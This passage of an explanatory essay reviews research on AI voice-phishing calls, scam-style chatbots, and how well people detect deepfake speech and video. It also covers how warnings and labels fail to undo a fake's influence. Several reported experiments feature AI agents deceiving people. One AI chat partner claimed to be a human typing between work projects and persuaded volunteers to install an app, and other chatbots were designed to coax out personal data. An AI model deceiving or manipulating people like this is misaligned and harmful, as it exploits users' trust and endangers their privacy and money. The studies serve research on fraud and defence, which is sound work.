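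The participants may also have differed from the public in how easily they could be fooled. The Lisbon team accepted only people who had told Prolific they were willing to join studies involving deception. Such people might well expect a trick, which would make them harder to fool. But of the 1,099 people who took up the study, 781 returned it unfinished. The researchers suspect that many had reserved several studies at once, but the study also asked for a working phone number. Anyone wary enough to refuse would have dropped out before the first call, which would leave a group that was easier to fool. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

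The researchers also ran the four groups one after another instead of assigning people to warnings at random. Timing is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 77% versus 33%, though it might explain smaller ones.

The experiment's most serious limitation for the question of stated skepticism is that it measured how well warnings protect people, not how well their own doubts do. The researchers didn't ask participants beforehand how much they trusted callers, and didn't report how many of those who later admitted to distrust had disclosed the secret. Later experiments with chatbots are better evidence of what happens to doubts that people form and voice themselves.

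### Newer voices

AI voices have improved since the Lisbon calls. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026) tested six voice models on 4,100 US adults, about 17 times as many people as in Lisbon. To reach that scale, the researchers replaced live calls with a recording or transcript, in most cases of a scam call, and asked each participant whether they would comply.

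Overall, 16.5% said they would or might comply, but the rate varied widely by type of scam. Calls about a supposed problem with a Mastercard or Gmail account had the lowest compliance. Compared with the Mastercard call, a request for a donation roughly tripled the odds of compliance, and a cloned voice playing a sister in distress raised them more than fivefold, for a compliance rate of 36.1%. The researchers presumably couldn't clone the voice of each listener's own sister, so a real call of this kind might be more convincing.

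These figures aren't comparable with the Lisbon ones. Counting "unsure" as compliance raises them, but participants were predicting their own behavior with no one waiting for an answer, and such predictions were far too low in the phone-search experiment.

The best predictor of compliance was how persuasive the caller sounded, whether or not listeners took the voice for an AI. That fits the Lisbon result, where at least 81 people said they had suspected a machine and told it a secret anyway. The team's summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, adds that listeners rated callers worse on every measure when the content was a scam than when it was neutral, as did people who read transcripts. So scam content raised suspicion even without a voice, but not enough to stop some listeners from complying.

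Heiding and colleagues found no sign that AI callers persuade people in ways that humans can't, and they conclude that the main danger is lower cost. They estimate that a human caller on US wages would lose about $27 an hour, while the best AI voices would make $1 to $3, though recovering the cost of building the system would still take more than 200 days of nonstop calling. But US wages are a questionable benchmark for a criminal industry that runs partly on forced labor. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficked workers. Insiders told them that such workers were still cheaper than paying for AI models to run whole conversations.

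### A week of messages

The same team also ran an experiment in which doubts came up naturally. They told volunteers they were studying how people form relationships online, and asked them to chat on WhatsApp with each of two partners for at least 15 minutes a day for seven days. One partner was a person and the other was an AI agent, but the volunteers believed both were people. Both partners followed an agenda based on real scam manuals, although the conversations stayed platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment platform in a real fraud.

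Of the 22 people who finished, 46% agreed to the AI's request and 18% to the human's, and they reported more trust in the AI partner. The gap in compliance is less impressive than it looks, because it amounts to about ten people against four and the requests differed. According to Wired's *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026), the AI asked people to test an app, while the human asked them to try a video game. Many people would sooner do a friend a favor than install a game. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, while real scammers have more practice and much stronger reasons to succeed.

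Some volunteers suspected an AI partway through the week, usually because their partner seemed to know too much, but nearly all of them later decided that the partner was human. One asked the partner outright whether he was using AI to answer, and believed him when he said he was typing between work projects. When the agent forgot a volunteer's name, the volunteer accepted its apology for being forgetful. In these cases the volunteers stated a specific, correct doubt and still gave it up. Like the Arup employee, they tested their suspicion against evidence provided by the party they suspected.

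Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 picked the right one. Gressel and colleagues attributed this mostly to hindsight, which is also a reason to discount the early suspicions people reported in the Lisbon study.

Doubt protected people better in an experiment where the chatbot's behavior repeatedly gave them cause for it. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, randomly assigned 502 people to chat with an ordinary chatbot or with one designed to collect personal details. The participants knew they were talking to an AI but did not know its purpose. More than 90% of those who talked to a data-collecting chatbot disclosed something personal, compared with 24% of people who saw a form asking for similar details in return for a more personalized chat.

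Some of these chatbots asked for personal details at every turn, either directly or after answering the user's question. They collected the most information, but users felt they asked for too much and often gave false answers. The researchers sampled participants who admitted to this and checked their details against Prolific's records. They confirmed 40 cases, 33 of which involved these pushier chatbots. A third design offered sympathy, told stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality. It collected less than the pushy ones but clearly more than an ordinary chatbot. People trusted it about as much as the ordinary one and rarely lied to it, and only 4 of the 40 confirmed cases were its users. Suspicion protected people in this experiment by changing what they typed, but that depended on the chatbot being pushy.

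The scam insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed described sorting targets early in contact and dropping those who were short of money, slow to reply or persistently doubtful. Stubborn skeptics therefore get some protection, because the scammer gives up on them. It also means that the people who are eventually asked for money are disproportionately those whose doubts, if they had any, gave way to a friendly explanation.

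## Rising distrust of recorded speech without better detection

The Lisbon experiment did not show whether warnings made people better at spotting dishonest callers or just more likely to refuse any caller. Researchers have twice run an online game about recorded speech that can distinguish between these effects.

### The same game in 2021 and 2026

Müller, Pizzi and Williams (2021), in *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes*, used a game in which people judged whether clips of English speech were authentic or fake. After each answer, the game showed the correct answer and a machine detector's guess. The study analyzed results from 472 people who played at least ten rounds, with fakes from 13 speech systems. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, repeated the game with 138 systems and collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people.

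In 2021, players correctly identified 72.9% of the fakes and 72.7% of the real clips. In 2026 they identified nearly as many of the fakes (71.2%) but only 64.1% of the real clips. Müller and Choong conclude that people are no worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech but increasingly distrust real speech. They suggest that this loss of trust may be a greater threat than deception. Their claim about growing distrust holds up better than their claim about hearing flaws.

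### Separating skill from suspicion

Signal detection theory measures discrimination and response bias separately. It assumes that each clip gives the listener an impression of how fake it sounds. Impressions of real clips form one bell curve, and impressions of fakes form another with a higher average. The curves overlap, so the listener must choose a cutoff and answer "fake" to anything above it.

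Discrimination, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. A listener with a *d′* of 0 can't tell real from fake. Response bias, written *c*, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the averages. It is 0 for an unbiased listener, negative for one inclined to say "fake" and positive for one reluctant to.

Both measures come from two proportions: the share of fakes that listeners call fake (the hit rate) and the share of real clips that they call fake (the false-alarm rate). The function *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Then:

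*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

Müller and Choong report neither measure. The table is the author's own calculation from their percentages.

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.729 | 0.712 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.273 | 0.359 |
| *z*(hit rate) | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| *z*(false-alarm rate) | −0.60 | −0.36 |
| Discrimination, *d′* | 1.21 | 0.92 |
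| Response bias, *c* | 0.00 | −0.10 |

The 2026 players were worse at telling real speech from fake, with discrimination down by about a quarter. They had also become slightly more inclined to say "fake". With a *d′* of 0.92 and no bias toward either answer, they would have been right about 67.7% of the time on both kinds of clip. Of the 8.6-point fall in accuracy on real speech, about 5 points therefore come from poorer discrimination and 3.6 from greater suspicion. Accuracy on fakes held steady because the greater suspicion offset the poorer discrimination.

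Detection also varied widely with the system that produced the fake. Players caught 75.4% of clips from an older family of speech systems but 61.3% of those from commercial services. For the commercial voices, *d′* was only about 0.65, and a fraudster can choose which system to use.

### What else changed between the games

The 2026 players faced different and often better fakes, so the decline in discrimination does not mean that people became worse listeners. The real clips changed too. Some came from LJSpeech, a set of recordings of one woman reading books aloud that developers often use to train synthetic voices. A player who had just heard a fake in that voice might well judge a real recording of the woman to be fake.

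The 2026 players also had less practice. They averaged 20 rounds, compared with 32 in 2021, and the researchers included anyone who had played at least five rounds instead of ten. People improve over roughly their first 20 rounds, so some of the drop may reflect inexperience.

The published figures also don't match the game's design, in which real and fake clips play equally often. An even mix would give an overall accuracy of 67.7% in 2026, but the paper reports 68.7%, which fits only if about 65% of the judgments concerned fakes. If players heard that mix, and learned the right answer after every round, they had good reason to say "fake" more often. Alternatively, the researchers may have dropped some real clips when they cleaned the data, in which case the players never heard the imbalance.

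The players chose to take part, and most were fairly young. People who seek out a game about deepfakes may be more suspicious than the general public, although this was presumably also true in 2021.

Studies of video suggest a similar shift. *Fooled twice* (Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra, 2021) tested 210 people on 16 short videos, telling them that each had a 50% chance of being a deepfake. They still answered "authentic" 67% of the time, for a *c* of 0.52, and recognized about 75% of the real videos but only 40% of the fakes. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 973 Americans in November 2025 on silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them generated by recent AI models. Their *c* was 0.02, which means they had almost no lean toward "real". Their *d′* was still low at 0.66, compared with 0.48 in the earlier study. The two studies used different kinds of fake,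 so the comparison is only suggestive.

### When almost every recording is real

Fakes are common in these experiments and, for most people, rare outside them. Suppose that 1 recording in 1,000 is fake and a listener judges 1,000 of them with the 2026 success rates. She has a 71.2% chance of catching the one fake. She also wrongly suspects 35.9% of the 999 real recordings, which makes about 359 false alarms. Her alarms are therefore right about once in 500 times. In symbols, if π is the share of recordings that are fake:

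P(fake, given an alarm) = (hit rate × π) / (hit rate × π + false-alarm rate × (1 − π)) ≈ 0.002

*Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (Lewis, Vu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same formula to show that someone who detects fakes no better than chance learns nothing from their own suspicion and has to rely entirely on what they believed beforehand. The 2026 listener does a little better, since the probability of a fake doubles from 0.1% to 0.2% when she is suspicious.

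If she checks every alarm, she keeps finding that the recording was genuine. At one alarm a day, she would wait more than a year on average to catch a fake. Each check takes time and may offend an honest caller, so she learns to ignore the feeling, and she is nearly always right to. But when a fraudster calls, she will probably have the same feeling and ignore it out of habit. People who review AI output that is seldom wrong have a similar problem.

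A better detector would not fix this on its own. Müller and Choong's detector was right 94.5% of the time, but if it were equally accurate on real and fake speech, only 1 in 59 of its alarms would be correct at this base rate.

Weak suspicion is more useful when fakes are more common and checking is easy. In the Lisbon example, putting a caller off was worthwhile whenever the chance of fraud was above about 1%. Suppose that 1 in 100 callers who use a boss's voice to ask for something sensitive is a fake. If the voice sounds real to the listener, the chance of a fake drops to about 0.5%, and she can reasonably go ahead. If it sounds fake, the chance rises to about 2%, and she should defer. She is no better at detecting fakes than before, but her suspicion now improves her decisions.

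Some of the growing suspicion is therefore justified. If fakes become more common, listeners should become more willing to judge speech fake. The mistake is being equally suspicious of everything, when an urgent request for money deserves far more doubt than a podcast.

### How accurate people are, and how accurate they think they are

Players in the listening game did better than people do in most tests. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an overall accuracy of 55.5%, with a confidence interval of 48.9% to 62.1%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy was highest for speech, at 62.1%, but that figure is based on only eight estimates and has an interval of 38% to 83%. For faces, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues,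 2026) combined 36 studies and found an accuracy of 56.1%, slightly above chance.

People often overestimate their ability to detect synthetic media. After each video, Köbis and colleagues asked participants how likely they were to be right. The average answer was between 74% and 83% for each of the 16 videos, but participants were right only 57.6% of the time. They also overestimated their total score, even when an accurate estimate would have earned them a bonus.

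Whether people appear overconfident seems to depend on what they are asked to estimate. The Americans in Xue and colleagues' study expected to classify 62% of the videos correctly and got 62.5% right, though that average hides large individual errors in both directions. But participants ranked themselves about 13 percentile points too high against other Americans. Those who were too sure of their individual judgments were more likely to believe videos were real and more willing to share them.

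Hearing or seeing a fake doesn't reliably make people less sure of their judgment. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, Chen and Goh (2026) had 195 young adults judge clips of public figures. Average confidence was 3.57 out of 5 for real videos and 3.56 for deepfakes, although accuracy was 79% for real videos and 72% for deepfakes. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* also reports no difference in confidence between real and fake faces, or between real and fake voices. Someone who waits to feel unsure before checking a caller's identity would therefore miss many fakes. Confident judgments are sometimes more likely to be right, however. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of AI-generated images as legal evidence, people were right about 30% of the time when they rated their confidence at 2 out of 7, and 82% of the time when they rated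 it at 7.

Confidence in one's general ability is an even weaker guide. Lewis and colleagues found no link between people's confidence in their detection skills and whether they spotted the deepfake. In the 2021 listening game, self-rated computer skill made no difference. In 2026, players who rated themselves as experts scored only about 4 points higher than everyone else. Xue and colleagues found that people who rated their AI literacy highly were more overconfident on every measure in the study.

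### Practice helps more than motivation

Köbis and colleagues tested two ways of getting people to try harder at spotting deepfakes. One group read a passage on the dangers of deepfakes, and another could win £3 for a correct answer. Out of 16 videos, the first group got an average of 9.3 right and the second 9.2, compared with 9.1 for people who received neither. Most participants reported being highly motivated anyway, so there was little room to raise their effort.

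Telling people whether they were right seems to work better. Among people who played at least 20 rounds of the 2021 listening game, accuracy rose from 67% in the first ten rounds to 80% afterward. The gain was smaller in 2026, from 67% in players' first five rounds to 71% for those past their fifteenth. Part of that gain may have come from weaker players quitting, since only 136 of the 1,768 players reached round 50. In both years, accuracy stopped improving after about 20 rounds.

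Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling the Mind Twice*, showed 110 people 40 videos, gave them the right answer after each one, and then showed them the same videos again. Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0% on one set of videos and from 59.5% to 68.2% on another. Participants caught more fakes without calling more real videos fake, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. But they still misjudged nearly a third of the videos after being told every answer, and their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 12 points.

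Diel and colleagues found an average accuracy of 65.1% in experiments that tried to improve detection with methods such as feedback and AI assistance. In The Conway Daily Sun, a researcher describes a study in which both written information and interactive games made people better at spotting political deepfakes. Training can evidently help, but nobody in these studies was under pressure from a caller, and even at 65% accuracy people are wrong about one time in three.

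### What generic warnings do

Most people receive no training, only warnings that deepfakes exist, usually from the news. Lewis and colleagues tested people with and without a warning, using five clips of the actor Tom Cruise. Without a warning, 32.9% of people who saw a deepfake among the clips reported noticing something out of the ordinary, compared with 34.1% of people who saw only genuine clips. People who had already heard of deepfakes were about 12 percentage points more likely to report something odd, but they were not significantly better at noticing when a deepfake was present.

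A third group learned that at least one of the five clips was a deepfake and had to say which. Only 21.6% chose the deepfake and nothing else. Another 45% selected more than one clip, so they mislabeled at least one genuine video. People had some skill, since 39% of those who chose a single clip chose the right one, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The test was also strict, because a person who is right about each video 65% of the time would judge all five correctly only 12% of the time. The experiment can't show how much the warning improved detection, because the warned and unwarned groups answered different questions, but it does show that knowing a fake is present doesn't enable most people to find it.

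*The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) tested a warning closer to what people see in the news. It said that computer scientists were increasingly worried about deepfakes, which can make people appear to say things they never said. The warning appeared above a video of an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Some viewers saw the real recording and others saw a face-swapped version. On a seven-point scale, the warning raised belief that the video was fake by 0.5 points for the deepfake and 0.73 points for the real recording. The difference between those effects could be due to chance, but the study found no sign that the warning helped viewers tell the two apart.

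In a second experiment, 1,925 people who knew that Mitt Romney was a Republican watched a genuine clip from 2002 in which he promised to protect abortion rights. The warning raised the share who agreed that the clip was a deepfake from 24.2% to 34.6%. Though accurate, it also cut the share who correctly said that Romney had once supported access to abortion by 14 points.

These results may overstate the effect of ordinary news coverage. The warning stood directly above the clip, so viewers might reasonably have taken it as a sign that the clip was suspect. In daily life, days or weeks may pass between a news report and a video, but people also hear such warnings many times. Ternovski and colleagues make both points and caution that other ways of informing people might avoid the problem. Other researchers have tested how warnings that identify a particular fake affect judgments of guilt. Those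 warnings at least don't cast suspicion on every video.

Disclosure labels may also spread doubt. In a study of 100 people, participants who first watched AI-generated videos clearly identified as such reported more doubt about the authenticity of later, human-made videos than a group that had seen no AI videos (Wolf, Samaradivakara et al., 2026, *Seeing Is Not Believing*).

### The liar's dividend

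As the public learns about deepfakes, people caught on real recordings can more easily dismiss the evidence as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the liar's dividend. In 2023, for instance, Tesla's lawyers argued in a suit over a fatal crash that recorded statements by Elon Musk might be deepfakes.

People can mistake a real recording for a fake even when no one is lying about it. Ternovski and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania woman whom police accused of trying to get high-school cheerleaders thrown off their squad by fabricating a video of them vaping. Forensic experts found no sign of manipulation, and the officer who arrested her said he had relied on his "naked eye."

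Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested the idea in *The Liar's Dividend* through five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants learned of a scandal involving a real politician, and some then saw a statement in which he dismissed it as misinformation. The denial reduced the loss of support when participants read about the scandal. According to Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*, 44% of people who read about the scandal in one experiment said they would not support the politician, and a false claim of misinformation lowered that to between 32% and 34%. The claim also influenced members of the opposing party. When the scandal was on video, the researchers mostly found no effect.

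A smaller experiment from Germany found that politicians can benefit from falsely calling a real video a deepfake. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, along with an allegation that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either the politician's apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. The two politicians' leadership ratings were 4.4 and 4.1 out of 7 when they lied, and 3.0 each when they apologized. The lie also made people more inclined to think the footage was fake.

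The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In their video experiments, Schiff and colleagues compared a denial with silence, while Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology, which confirms that the politician was drunk. Some of the liars' advantage may therefore reflect the damage that confessing does. The German results support this, because belief that the video was fake explained only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings. Slurred speech is also easier to explain away than a clear statement on camera, because it is weak evidence of drunkenness. The German participants were mostly students who had probably never heard of either politician, and the lie had no measurable effect on their trust in the media.

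## Videos that viewers know are fake

Generic warnings make people suspicious of real and fake recordings alike. A warning about a specific recording should work better, because it directs doubt at the right item and the viewer doesn't have to detect the fake herself. A recording also can't be adapted to overcome her doubts as she watches. It is unclear whether someone who accepts that a video is fake also stops treating it as evidence.

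### A confession in a bar

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested this in three experiments, reported in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. In two of them, American participants watched a one-minute video of John Carter, an invented local government official, that looked as if someone had secretly filmed him in a bar. *Seeing is Believing*, an earlier version of the paper, includes the script. Carter admits taking a bribe, says the police can't prove it because it was all in cash, and mentions a safety deposit box in Jersey. He stops talking when someone walks past.

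To make the deepfake, the researchers filmed one actor speaking these lines and swapped in another actor's face. Other participants saw the unaltered recording. A control group saw it with the noise of a slot machine covering the incriminating words.

The last experiment, with British participants, replaced Carter with Amelia Palmer, a fictional vegan influencer who apologizes to her followers for eating a burger. An AI system generated the whole video after training on three minutes of footage of an actress telling an unrelated story.

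Before the video, some participants read a generic warning that deepfakes exist. Others read that "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". A short explanation of the term followed each warning. After watching, participants rated Carter's guilt, or whether someone had really seen Palmer eating a burger, from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"). Zero meant "impossible to say", the right answer for anyone with no evidence. They also explained their ratings in their own words. The table gives the share who leaned toward guilt and cited the content of the video as a reason.

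| Experiment | Video | No warning | Generic warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | Deepfake | – | – | 53.3% |
| | Control | 12.0% | – | – |
| 2 (275 people) | Deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| | Real | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| | Control | 10.4% | – | – |
| 3 (223 people) | Deepfake | 87.5% | – | 56.0% |
| | Real | 83.3% | – | 78.9% |

Without a warning, the deepfake did about as much damage as the real recording. In Experiment 2, the specific one-sentence warning reduced the share of viewers who judged John Carter guilty from 86.5% to 47.1%. Since 10.4% of the control group also judged him guilty, the warning removed only about half of the video's effect. Warned viewers in Experiment 1 also thought him less suitable for public office than the control group did.

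Clark and Lewandowsky conclude that regulators rely too heavily on transparency, such as the European Union's requirement to label deepfakes, and should consider removing or prohibiting harmful deepfakes. Their results support the first conclusion more firmly than the second, because a label that halves the harm may still be worth having.

The generic warning did not make viewers more likely to think the deepfake was fake, but it cut their average guilt rating from 2.14 to 0.73, close to the 0.62 after the specific warning. Perhaps a reminder that deepfakes exist makes viewers less sure of guilt without convincing them that this particular video is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against generic warnings because they make viewers unsure about genuine footage too.

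They also put the specific warning, falsely, on the real recording of Carter confessing. With the warning, the share of viewers who judged him guilty based on the recording fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. In Experiment 3, a false warning made little difference (83.3% without it, 78.9% with it), and viewers were not noticeably more likely to call the real video fake.

Warned viewers who concluded that the deepfake was fake seem to have judged the footage for themselves. In each experiment, between 62% and 80% of them pointed to something in the video, such as a visual flaw, while only 20% to 43% mentioned the warning. The warning may have led them to look for flaws they would otherwise have missed. But if people accept a warning mainly when they can see for themselves that it is right, warnings will become less effective as the flaws disappear.

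### Viewers who called the video fake

Some of these viewers read a warning, watched the deepfake and then said it was a deepfake. They are the closest match in the experiments to people who state their skepticism, and about half of them still used the video against Carter or Palmer. Each figure in the right-hand column of the table below is the difference between two published counts.

| Experiment | Judged guilty because of the video, among those who called it fake | Same, among other warned viewers |
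|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 of 52 (53.8%) | 12 of 23 (52%) |
| 2 | 21 of 47 (44.7%) | 20 of 27 (74%) |
| 3 | 15 of 30 (50.0%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |

Of the 47 people in Experiment 2, 19 had read only the generic warning and reached the right conclusion by themselves. Across all three experiments, 50% of those who called the video fake relied on it, compared with 64% of the other warned viewers and about 11% of viewers in the control groups. In Experiment 1, those who called the video fake relied on it no less than the other warned viewers did.

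These figures count as "calling it fake" a wide range of answers, because the researchers grouped "maybe", "probably" and "definitely" together when they sorted the responses. Someone who thought that the video was maybe fake and Carter maybe guilty would land in the left-hand column, and that pair of opinions can be perfectly reasonable. Let *f* be the probability a viewer puts on the video being fake, and *b* the probability she would put on Carter's guilt if she had never seen it. If a real confession would settle the matter and a fake one tells her nothing, then:

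P(guilty) = (1 − *f*) + *f* × *b*

Suppose she is 80% sure that the video is fake. If she would otherwise have given Carter a 50% chance of being corrupt, the formula gives 0.6, so "probably fake" and "maybe guilty" are consistent. If she would otherwise have given him a 5% chance, it gives 0.24, and she should not lean toward guilt. The control group's average answer was close to "impossible to say", which is nearer to the first case. Results for viewers who were certain that the video was fake would help settle the question, but the paper reports only the combined group.

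### What else the viewers might have meant

John Carter doesn't exist, so participants had to imagine that he did, and then imagine that the video of him was fake within the story. Some may have confused the two fictions. The video was almost the only thing they knew about Carter, so they could easily have taken its contents as the story they were supposed to judge.

Clark and Lewandowsky raise this problem and offer two replies. First, they note that people routinely judge characters in films, and that few would call a murderer in a film innocent because the film is fiction. Second, none of the participants' written explanations showed confusion about the setup. The film comparison seems to support the objection more than the reply. A filmgoer is right to treat the footage as what happened in the story, and a participant who did the same with Carter would have misread the task without being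 gullible about evidence. The written explanations are better support, although confused people don't usually write that they are confused. Clark and Lewandowsky concede that participants may have misread the task this way.

The researchers have a stronger answer to the worry that participants were trying to outguess the experiment. Participants who suspected the warning was a trick would have said the video was real, but those who said it was fake still used it.

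Another objection is that the warning "This video is a deepfake" describes the footage, and a man can be corrupt even if someone fabricates his confession. A viewer might even suppose that the forger chose Carter because of rumors about him. This explains why warned viewers didn't switch to "not guilty". It is a much weaker explanation of why they rated him guiltier than the control group did and gave the video as the reason.

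The groups were also small. Only 34 people in Experiment 2 saw the deepfake of Carter with the specific warning, so the true figure behind the 47.1% could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 63%. Even 31% is well above the control group's 10.4%.

### A fake witness and larger groups

In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), including Clark and Lewandowsky, ran two experiments, each with 1,250 British participants, or about 250 per condition. Participants first read a 399-word briefing about a hit-and-run crash. It included a passer-by's account of a white sedan speeding off, a description of the victim's injuries, and a statement by a local politician, Christian Whittaker, who complained about the road and promised that the police would catch the culprit. The briefing did not identify the driver.

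Most participants then watched a deepfake in which a woman on a community podcast says she saw the crash and recognized Whittaker from his posters. The warning was stronger than Carter's and described the video as "flagged as a deepfake, and therefore the content is likely to be false". A control group read only the briefing.

Every group that saw the deepfake thought Whittaker guiltier than the control group did, whether or not it had been warned. The warning did lower guilt ratings in both experiments, accounting for about 13% of the variation in one and 6% in the other.

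The researchers also tried to weaken the deepfake by making the woman less credible. In the first experiment they gave her an Indian accent in some versions and a British one in others, because earlier research found that listeners tend to trust foreign accents less. Participants believed the Indian-accented version more, possibly because British listeners notice the flaws in a synthetic voice more easily when the accent is their own.

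In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. The unflattering introduction lowered the guilt ratings, but even combined with the warning, it only about halved the deepfake's effect compared with viewers who heard she was a doctor and got no warning. The warning reduced the effect much more when the witness was introduced as a doctor, presumably because viewers believed the socialite less to begin with.

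It is odd for a warning's effect to depend on whether the woman is a doctor or a fraudster, because if the video is fake, she never said any of it.

Warned viewers also rated the voiceover as less reliable, although the warning applied only to the video. The voiceover was also synthetic, but nobody had told them. Some of their doubt about the video evidently spread to the material around it.

These experiments remove the objection about small groups and much of the objection about wording, because the warning covered the content as well as the footage. The objection about fiction remains, and no warning cleared Whittaker or named another driver. The warning would probably have less effect outside a laboratory, because participants saw it alone on the screen for at least five seconds, and most labels in a news feed get less attention than that.

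### Why a false claim keeps its influence

Psychologists found continued influence in plain text long before deepfakes existed. In a version of the standard experiment that Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published in 1994, people read messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet was empty. Readers remembered the correction, but many still brought up the paint when the researchers asked questions such as why there was so much smoke.

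The usual explanation is that people build a mental account of how an event happened, and a correction removes part of that account without replacing it, so they would rather keep a discredited cause than have none. Johnson and Seifert found that readers relied on the paint much less when the correction offered another cause, such as arson.

Spearing and colleagues apply this explanation to the Christian Whittaker case. Their briefing doesn't say who was driving the car. The deepfake identifies a driver, and the warning discredits that identification without replacing it. The explanation fits the John Carter case less well, because participants had no crime to explain before they saw the video, yet the fake confession kept its influence there too. A gap in the story may strengthen the effect without being necessary for it.

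If the account is right, a warning should work better when it fills the gap, for instance by explaining who made the fake and why. Spearing and colleagues suggest testing this, but neither team has.

In 1991 the psychologist Daniel Gilbert offered a different explanation. Following Spinoza, he argued that understanding a claim involves accepting it, if only for a moment. In his account, rejecting the claim is a separate, later step that takes effort, so a tired or distracted person may never do it. Gilbert contrasted this with the common-sense view, which he traced to Descartes, that we first understand a claim and then decide whether to accept it.

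Gilbert and his colleagues had evidence that people first believe a statement and only then reject it. In a 1990 study, participants learned statements about an invented vocabulary, such as "a monishna is a star", and then learned whether each one was true or false. On some trials the researchers interrupted them with a task, which led them to remember false statements as true but not true statements as false. In a 1993 study, people read crime reports in which false details appeared in red. Readers who also had to watch for certain digits recommended prison terms nearly twice as long when the false details made the crime sound worse as when they made it sound milder. The false details made little difference to undistracted readers.

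Later work has narrowed the theory. Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Alexander Todorov argued in 2005 that Gilbert's statements were unusual, because learning that a monishna is not a star tells you nothing about what a monishna is. When a statement's falsity was informative, interruptions no longer made people remember it as true. Tobias Richter and colleagues found in 2009 that distracted readers could still reject false statements quickly if they knew something about the subject. Chris Street, a critic of truth-default theory, and Daniel Richardson reported in 2015 that the lean toward belief shrinks when people may answer that they are unsure. These results suggest that people automatically believe mostly claims they know little about and whose falsity would tell them nothing.

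An accusation against a stranger is that kind of claim. A viewer who learns that Carter's confession is fake knows no more about his honesty than before, and the same is true of Whittaker's driving. So both explanations point to the same weakness in deepfake warnings, which remove information without replacing it.

Gilbert's theory can't be the whole explanation, though. Clark and Lewandowsky's participants were warned before the video and answered questions without being rushed. In Gilbert's experiments, people in those conditions mostly managed to disbelieve. The theory may matter more on a live call, where the caller can keep the listener too busy to reject what she has just heard, but no one in these studies faced that pressure.

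### Lower opinions of real politicians

A fake video can change how viewers feel about a person as well as what they believe about the facts, such as whether the person is guilty. A correction may affect those feelings differently from the factual beliefs.

*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment by Michael Hameleers and three colleagues, published as *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). They surveyed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times over a week in 2021. Some Americans saw a deepfake in which Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, sympathized with the rioters who had broken into the Capitol. Some Dutch participants saw one in which Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, delivered an anti-immigrant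 speech. Others saw genuine speeches.

Viewers found the deepfakes of Pelosi and Buma much less believable than the genuine videos, but their opinions of the two politicians still fell. The drop was largest among the politicians' own supporters, since opponents already had low opinions of them.

The researchers tested two defenses. Before the video, participants read a media-literacy notice with tips on questioning sources and spotting fabricated news, which had almost no effect. A fact-check straight after the video refuted the politician's supposed statements point by point. It made people believe the video even less, but it didn't restore their opinion of the politician. The political scientist Emily Thorson had found something similar with written claims, and in 2016 she named the lingering attitude a "belief echo".

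By the end of the week, most of the damage had faded on its own. Ching and colleagues had worried that a fake's influence might instead grow through a "sleeper effect", in which people forget why they discounted a message before they forget the message itself. None of the 22 studies they reviewed had followed viewers over time, so the week-long experiment is useful evidence that the effect on opinions can be short. In the American group, however, seeing the video twice deepened the damage, and people who see a fake online often see it more than once. Even a few days of lower opinion would matter just before an election.

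Doubting a video may still offer some protection against it, even when the average viewer seems both doubtful and disappointed in the person shown. The Pelosi video could produce those averages if most viewers dismissed it and a minority believed it and turned sharply against her. The content of a video also matters. *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024), an experiment with 1,187 Americans and Dutch people, found that viewers considered a deepfake with plausible statements much more credible than one with implausible statements, but the implausible one did more harm to the politician. An outrageous statement is harder to believe, but it does more damage to a reputation if anyone believes it even a little.

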